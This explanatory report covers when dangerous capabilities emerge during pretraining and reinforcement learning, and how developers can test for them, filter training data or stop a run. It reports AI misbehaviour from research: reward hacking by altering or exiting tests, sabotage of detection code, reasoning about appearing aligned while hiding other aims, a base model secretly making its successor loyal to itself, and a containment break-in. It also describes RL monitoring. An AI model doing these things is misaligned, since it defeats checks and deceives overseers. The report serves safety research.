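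The models studied were also well below the frontier. Pretraining the larger Olmo model took about 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is a twentieth of the amount above which models began to do well in the Korean reasoning study described earlier. Companies have checkpoints of their frontier models but rarely publish them, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that broad jumps don't occur in those models. The switches were more strongly related across datasets in larger models, and if that trend continues, a frontier model's switches might happen on many tasks at once.

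The main reason to expect smooth progress in general ability is that separate jumps average out. Suppose a model acquires 10,000 skills at independent, random times during a 100-day training run. It will acquire about 100 a day, and the daily number will usually be within 10 or 20 of that. A day with 200 would be practically impossible. General ability would leap only if the model acquired many skills together, which could happen if they all depended on one missing skill that it then learned.

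Success on a dangerous task can jump much more easily than general ability. Suppose a task needs ten skills and the model succeeds only if all ten work. If nine of the skills are each 99% reliable and the tenth improves from 2% to 98%, success on the whole task rises from about 2% to 90%. A change too small to notice in the loss would have made the task practical. If the other nine skills were each only 80% reliable, the same improvement would raise success from 0.3% to 13%. So gaining one missing skill can make a task practical, but only if the other skills are already reliable, which testers can check.

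There is some evidence that pretraining works this way. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models mostly learned the combined tasks after their parts. Scores on combinations that involved spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout, which fits the idea that one hard step can block a whole task.

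The order in which skills appeared was also similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order every time. This is compatible with the random timing in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, because copying can come before arithmetic in every run even if the date of each varies. An order like this would help developers judge which skills are likely to come next, but not when they will appear. These tasks are also far simpler than planning a cyberattack.

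The averaging argument therefore seems sound for general ability but much less reassuring about any particular harmful task. How much damage a base model could do with such a skill is a separate question.

### How often developers would have to test

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, reports that the larger model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days. At that average speed, training on 20 billion tokens takes about four hours, so the model's score in Wen and colleagues' subtraction test collapsed and recovered within eight hours. A developer who tested one checkpoint a week would have had less than a 5% chance of catching the collapse.

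Testing every four hours would mean 600 rounds in a 100-day run. Automated tests could run that often, especially short ones like Wen and colleagues', but a full alignment assessment takes too much expert work. Frequent testing would therefore have to rely on a small set of short, automated tests chosen in advance.

A lasting gain is easier to detect. Weekly tests would find it within a week, and after about three and a half days on average. If the developer has saved checkpoints more often than it tests them, it can also work out later when the skill appeared. Baherwani and colleagues did this by testing the middle checkpoint of the run, then the middle one of whichever half contained the change, and so on. With 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests. This method fails if a skill comes and goes, as in the Olmo models.

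Even frequent tests can miss a capability if they measure the wrong thing. A checkpoint that has learned the answers to dangerous questions may still score zero because it hasn't learned the answer format, as happened with some of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen copies. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, but this method doesn't work for an attack that takes hours of work with tools.

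Researchers would like to predict jumps before they happen. In several small-scale studies, the internal structures behind a skill began to form before the skill showed in the model's answers. But according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all of this work is retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism after it has formed and then trace it back through saved checkpoints, which they can't do for a skill the model doesn't yet have. Work by Liu and colleagues has a similar limitation. They predicted the learning curves of combined tasks quite well from the model's internal activity, but they recorded that activity on prompts the model had already answered correctly.

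Forecasts based on fine-tuning avoid this problem. Developers can fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much earlier the skill appears as they add examples. In 2024, Snell and colleagues used this pattern to predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a successor uses ten times its predecessor's compute, a forecast made with models at the predecessor's level would cover roughly the first 40% of the run.

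## Dangerous capabilities that exist before alignment training

Alignment training usually begins after pretraining ends. The larger Olmo 3 model spent about 44 days in pretraining, so any skill it had by day 10 existed for more than a month before alignment training began. That delay is the same whether a skill appears abruptly or gradually.

Even a small base model can have considerable knowledge of dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6.9 billion weights that correctly answered half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. The test covers biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The model's knowledge came from general web text and a final set of higher-quality documents, without any fine-tuning to hold a conversation or refuse requests.

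### Knowledge, ability and disposition

A base model may have learned every step of a laboratory procedure but still be little use to someone who asks for it. It is trained to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer. Light fine-tuning can turn such knowledge into a usable ability. Interconnects reports that better post-training raised the open model OLMoE's score on its developers' tests from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

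Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise see post-training as drawing out what a model has already learned in pretraining. That seems right for facts, but it is less convincing for tasks that take hundreds of steps with tools, where the model may learn much of the skill through reinforcement learning.

A disposition is a tendency to use an ability in a certain way. Base models have no settled disposition, but they have leanings when a prompt casts them in a role. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls these leanings the "alignment prior", the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model draws on when it plays a given character. The researchers told base models "You are an AI assistant" and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant could secretly make its successor loyal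 to its own values. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, an ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time.

The model could not act on these choices, and its answers to two-option questions are weak evidence of what it would do if it could. The leanings still matter because post-training starts from them.

### Who could use a base model

Three claims, each only partly true, support treating this stage as especially dangerous: the base model already has a harmful ability, someone or something can use it, and nobody has tested for it. If all three hold, harm could come before alignment training begins.

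Whether a base model has a dangerous capability depends on the kind of harm. WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological misuse may also require other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools. A base model is closest to being dangerous when a would-be attacker mainly lacks information, and much further from it when the harm requires long autonomous work, such as breaking into a network.

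During pretraining, only people could use a dangerous capability. Employees with access to a checkpoint can fine-tune it on whatever they like. But some staff already run finished models without safeguards in normal testing, so the base model adds little to what a malicious insider could do.

Theft is the more serious possibility. Stolen weights are dangerous at any stage, and the absence of alignment training makes a stolen base model only slightly worse. A finished model has learned to refuse some requests, but O'Brien and colleagues say that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A finished model would also be more useful to the thief, since the developer has already done the expensive post-training. The main added danger of theft during pretraining is that the thief may have the capability before the developer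 knows it exists.

Developers can also test for dangerous abilities during pretraining, and Anthropic says it tests several checkpoints. Testing alignment is harder at this stage because most alignment tests are designed for models that converse and follow instructions. A base model's behaviour is also weak evidence of how the finished model will behave.

Developers have a fairly long time to test for a dangerous ability learned in pretraining before the model itself could use it to cause harm. That time lasts through the rest of pretraining and at least until the model receives tools in post-training. But someone could steal the model and misuse the ability at any time, even before the first test.

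### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid depending on that window by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on weapon-related biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier and restored those it classed as harmless. The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered data.

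The filtered models did about as well as chance when they could not see the answer options. They showed no loss on tests of general ability, and running both the list and the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

Anthropic's published results are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest,

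accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

so *k* fell from about 12% to 8%. That is a reduction of a third, but the unfiltered model knew very little to begin with. General knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant drop, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well on test examples can still filter pretraining data poorly. A large prompted model was their best classifier at spotting artificial examples of harmful text. But when they used a prompted model as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

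Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens from the training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Removing tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and caused no noticeable loss in other subjects.

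How well filtering withstands later fine-tuning depends on what counts as recovering the lost capability. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of weapon-related biology. The models resisted these attacks more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. But in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with a billion weights, and it needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. When they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text, the figure rose to 2.09 million tokens, which they acknowledge is still small.

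The two studies' figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in part because a model can relearn the vocabulary and style of medical prose much faster than specific facts.

All of these amounts are small in monetary terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. For the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, restoring the lost performance cost about $80 of computing time. They estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 if they had a suitable set of training documents.

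Getting those documents may be the harder part. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and actually dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering is therefore a real obstacle for an amateur with a downloaded model, but a group capable of stealing a frontier developer's weights could probably find the money and the experts.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered biology models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. But hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably also make the model a poor programmer.

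*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a pretraining method that steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a designated set of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. In a test on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, this removed biology knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. The method doesn't help if the model is stolen during training, because every checkpoint contains the knowledge until the developer deletes those weights.

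### Teaching alignment during pretraining

For dispositions, filtering alone can backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the same web data. They then gave each model standard safety fine-tuning, followed by a round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training even though nothing in it is harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at the end:

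| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus unsafe ones rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

A model that had seen only safe text did worst, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The team reduced the figure to about 8% by also adding a warning tag to unsafe training text and, when running the model, discarding partial answers that seemed likely to lead to the tag. All the fine-tuned models had looked about equally safe before the mathematics training, so safer pretraining mainly helped the good behaviour last.

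These changes had little effect on general ability. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), trained models on only safe text before adding the rewritten and refusal data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% and were highest for the models that had the safety data from the start. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that got the data after 20% or 60%.

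Tice and colleagues targeted misaligned goals instead of harmful requests. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave well. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which the team had written no matching documents, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the shares were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

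Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, though some of that may be chance, since the team did only one run of each kind. They also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of training kept most of the benefit, and this is cheaper and easier to revise. But a developer who does this in a 100-day run will have 90 days of checkpoints with no alignment training.

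Much of this might not survive a frontier company's post-training. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their fine-tuning examples didn't reward the opposite of what the documents taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested fine-tuning that did, using models with up to 110 billion weights. They continued pretraining one model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning ships to trade routes. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. With 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

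The effect was also weak under reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, training on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised examples came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning did. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may have better methods than those the team could reconstruct from public sources.

On this evidence, alignment during pretraining gives post-training a better starting point, and the benefit can survive harmless fine-tuning. But it doesn't survive even a little training toward misaligned behavior, which someone who had stolen the weights could easily do.

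### Testing a base checkpoint

Since a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, testers have to write their tests as text for it to continue. For a multiple-choice test, they can put a few solved questions first and then check which option the model gives the highest probability. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 solved examples in one of their tests. In a cloze test, testers leave the options out of the prompt, measure the probability the model gives each possible answer separately, and compare the results. To test for harmful leanings, Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into the openings of documents and checked whether the model completed them. An ordinary base model did so 44% of the time and a safety-pretrained one 11%.

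Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, which makes their unfiltered model's 50% much less impressive. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

For safety, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Suppose one model knows 60% of the answers but handles the question format properly only half the time, and guesses otherwise. By the formula above, it scores 70% when it handles the format and 25% when it doesn't, or 47.5% on average. A model that knows only 30% of the answers but always handles the format also scores 47.5%. The score doesn't show the difference between them, but a day of fine-tuning might raise the first model to 70% and leave the second at 47.5%.

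Developers can reduce this problem by including practice questions late in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did. They can also record the probability the model assigns to the text of the right answer, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

The most direct check is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint and test it again. But if the score rises, the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new rather than bringing out what it already knew. Fine-tuning on unrelated text helps separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their models on Wikipedia articles. The dangerous biology knowledge soon came back in models that had learned it and then had it suppressed by a post-training method. The filtered models' scores stayed low, as expected if they had little such knowledge to bring out.

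The speed of recovery can also help show whether knowledge was suppressed or filtered out. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models with suppressed medical knowledge improved steeply almost as soon as medical fine-tuning began, whereas filtered models improved gradually. A developer could make the same comparison between a checkpoint and a filtered model of similar size, but would have to pay for the second model.

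If an attack takes hours of work with tools, a brief fine-tune may reveal only a small part of what the checkpoint could learn to do. To see the rest, the developer would have to train a copy with much of the reinforcement learning planned for the finished model.

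## Capabilities gained during reinforcement learning

Between 2024 and 2026, reinforcement learning (RL) became one of the main sources of new abilities in frontier models. It works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. A model undergoing RL can often already follow instructions and use tools, so a new ability could do harm sooner than one that appears during pretraining.

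### How RL raises ability

In pretraining, a model learns from a fixed collection of text. In RL it learns from its own output, which *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) calls "on-policy" learning. In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then calculates

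advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Next time, the model will use the successful approaches slightly more often.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of *G* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, contains both a success and a failure with probability

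1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

For 16 attempts, this is 81% when *p* is 10%, but only 15% when *p* is 1% and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%.

During reinforcement learning, a skill can stay near zero for a long time and then improve quickly. In the simplest case, a single number θ determines the chance of success, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in whichever direction raises the average score. The chance of success then grows at a rate proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Compared with going from 10% to 90%, going from 1% to 10% takes 3.6 times as long, and going from 0.1% to 1% takes 34 times as long. A real model practises on thousands of problems, and what it learns from the easier ones may shorten the slow start. Still, a score that has barely moved for weeks is weak evidence that it will stay low.

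Long tasks slow this learning further because a single pass-or-fail result at the end carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses the example of tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time. The paper's guess is that o3 wrote about a million tokens per task. Training on such tasks would give the model less than one bit of information per million tokens, whereas in pretraining it learns from predicting every token.

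### How compute moved into RL

Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The RL methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper because post-training used so little to begin with. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

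Epoch thinks this explains why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but larger models are slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks. It would also have needed more experiments and more training problems, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. So OpenAI, in Epoch's view, pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as time allowed. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the pretraining losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

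| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o, according to the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis. The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. That gain is almost as large as the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Epoch's own index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

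Some of these gains come from the extra inference compute that reasoning models use, rather than from RL itself. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects using OpenAI's published results. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

Published figures on RL's share of training compute are patchy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months.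 At that pace, a company whose post-training compute started at 1% of its pretraining compute would use equal amounts for both after eight months.

After that, RL compute can't keep growing at the same speed unless the whole training budget grows as fast. In September 2025, Epoch expected that this pace could last little more than a year. More recent estimates of the split between RL and other training would need caution, since outsiders have misjudged even total training compute. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far below what outsiders had assumed.

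In 2026, pretraining became a major source of progress again. OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own computer code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a break in the trend in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, then began falling seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Ord had predicted that further large increases in RL compute would soon become impractical. Overall progress hasn't slowed since, but the faster gains in pretraining could be hiding a slowdown in RL.

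### Gains within one RL run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided early evidence of how much a model can gain in a single RL run. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model, which has 671 billion weights, by rewarding it for correct answers in the required format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The run took 100,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 500 chips.

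Ordinary post-training would have produced some of this gain. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports a score of 39.2% for the standard V3 model, which had been post-trained but not turned into a dedicated reasoning model. That accounts for about 24 points of R1-Zero's 55-point gain. R1-Zero's answers also became longer during the run, so it used more inference compute on each question. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" often mark this behaviour. But scores rose as training progressed, so the new habit needn't have caused a jump in accuracy.

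Khatri and colleagues studied how predictable such runs are, using more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They described a model's score after an amount *C* of RL compute with an S-shaped curve:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling on the score, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. A forecast for a larger model, fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours and extended to 45,000, was also accurate.

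Microsoft AI (2026) reports similarly steady progress for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, whose scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute over many thousands of steps.

These curves show average scores changing smoothly, but they can hide jumps for the same reason that a pretraining loss can. Khatri and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems, all similar to the ones in training. They usually left out the first 1,500 chip-hours, which made the fits less stable. Forecasts may be worse on tasks less similar to the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of their fitted curves depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

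A change in method can also raise the ceiling. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the software that generated answers and the software that adjusted the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that some methods that led in small runs fell behind in large ones. So although a developer can forecast the second half of a run from the first, the next run may still surprise them if it uses a different method.

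Better pretraining speeds up RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model surpassed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A successor with a much stronger base model might overtake its predecessor early in RL. For most of the run, it would then be more capable than any model the developer had tested.

### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

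If RL only brings out what a base model can already do, testers could in principle find a dangerous ability before RL begins. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues looked for such latent abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The RL-trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them across the benchmarks with tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, in one test with 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version.

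Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set. RL raises that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the expected score rises from 1% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the RL-trained model solves only half.

A model given many attempts is also more likely to guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. In one set, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. They concluded that RL had made existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers did teach new reasoning.

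Interconnects takes the same side, noting that RL on a few thousand problems can improve mathematics scores more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. The newsletter interprets this as a sign that the model already had the ability. But a model gets more practice than the number of problems suggests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a fairly short run of 200 steps produced more than 1.6 million attempts.

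*ProRL* (2025), the main evidence on the other side, found that longer training, of about 2,000 RL steps, could widen the range of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues found that the range widened on some tasks and narrowed on others. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in mathematics it mostly did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a set of programming contests, the range widened or narrowed depending on whether they had included programming problems in the training.

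They then compared the strategies that the base model and the RL-trained model used on 240 questions. The RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question, averaging 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, for example, the base model always compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 answers used a faster search method.

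This doesn't prove that RL created those strategies. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its attempts, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. Suppose the base model uses a working strategy only once in 10,000 attempts. The strategy then has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises its frequency to 1%, it will almost certainly appear.

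For short problems, most of the evidence favours the view that RL brings out and reweights existing abilities. On long tasks, however, RL can also combine steps that a model could already do separately. If a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently, it will complete the whole task about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so nobody could find the complete ability by sampling. If RL raises its success rate to 98% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Testers can therefore expect some warning before a model gains a new skill at short, checkable problems, but much less warning before it can carry out a long cyberattack.

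### Reward hacking

RL can also teach a model to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model might alter the tests meant to check its work. If the scoring doesn't detect the trick, training reinforces it as it would a legitimate solution.

Models make so many attempts during training that they are likely to find even obscure flaws. Cheng and colleagues' runs had 8,192 attempts per step. If a model found a particular trick by chance in one of every 10,000 attempts, it would have a 56% chance of finding it in the first step. Early successes then make the trick more common, especially on problems where honest attempts nearly always fail.

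*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what can follow when a model learns to reward hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, in some runs by continuing its training on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such hacks. One hack ended the test program early with a signal that normally means success.

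The model's scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply at the point in the training run when it learned to reward hack, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Half of its responses to questions about its goals contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

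This result is worrying because one narrow habit led to much broader misbehaviour, and the change was abrupt. It resembles the experiments described earlier in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers deliberately supplied both the knowledge and the opportunity. But the programming tasks were real, and developers can't be sure they have found every flaw in their own tasks.

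The usual remedy worked only partly. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted with tools. A developer who tested it only by talking to it might have approved it. Three other measures were effective:

- stopping the model from reward hacking in the first place, for example by penalising hacks that a classifier detects;
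- using more varied situations in safety training, including ones in which the model acts with tools;
- telling the model during RL that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting, which the researchers called inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. This is probably because hacking with permission no longer teaches the model that it is a rule-breaker. Developers would still have to deal with the hacking, which can make a model's work useless or dangerous even without wider misalignment.

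### Alignment during RL

RL checkpoints are easier to test for alignment than pretraining checkpoints because they can usually hold a conversation and carry out tasks, and their written reasoning sometimes shows why they did something. If a bad behavior appears at a known point in training, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, fix the scoring and continue. Repeating an RL run can also take much less compute than repeating pretraining. At R1-Zero's ratio of RL to pretraining compute, about 27 RL runs use as much compute as one pretraining run. This advantage shrinks as RL's share of compute grows, and it disappears if the two shares become equal.

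The test window may still be short. A model that learns to break into computers during RL may already be able to run code, so the window lasts until internal deployment only if the developer's containment holds. OpenAI's containment failed in the Hugging Face break-in, though that happened during an evaluation. Alignment training at the end of post-training would come too late to prevent a break-in during RL, and Anthropic's experiment suggests it might correct the behaviour only in situations similar to those it covers.

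In August 2026, the month after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it was applying its main alignment techniques across more stages of RL for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes four changes. The company is improving the models that score attempts so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. It is training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in scoring, tools or oversight. It is also adding more training on actions that could harm outside systems.

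OpenAI also requires monitoring of all RL that involves tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

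These measures address the right stage of training, but OpenAI gave no results in August showing how well they work. When one model scores another's behaviour, the model being scored can also learn to exploit that score. It is therefore important to keep some alignment tests out of training, so that developers can tell whether behaviour has improved or the model has only learned to get a better score.

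The growing role of RL also complicates proposals to limit AI progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, along with other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, leaves out the whole RL stage. Using it as a limit would encourage companies to get more out of RL. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

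The earlier table supports the first part of Kaplan's argument. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a strict loss limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The second part, that more RL would be more dangerous, is less certain. Anthropic's reward hacking study gives a reason to believe it, but nobody has compared two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and the other with more RL, to see which is better aligned.

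Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that limiting pretraining perplexity would be a useful first step, though they note that Pachocki, who proposed it, named progress outside pretraining as a weakness (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If a company later abandoned the limit, it could apply all those methods at once, and its next model might improve very suddenly.

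## Stopping a training run partway through

A limit on capability is of little use unless companies can stop a training run that is about to cross it. They may also need to stop if testers find a dangerous skill on, say, day 40 of a 100-day run. Stopping a run is technically fairly easy, but it is much harder for a company to decide to stop, and to stay stopped while its competitors carry on.

### Halting, pausing, going back and abandoning

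"Stopping a run" can mean four things. A developer can halt the run, which means the chips stop computing. It can pause the run, which means to keep it halted until the developer has met some condition, such as fixing a security flaw. It can also return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently from there, or abandon the model.

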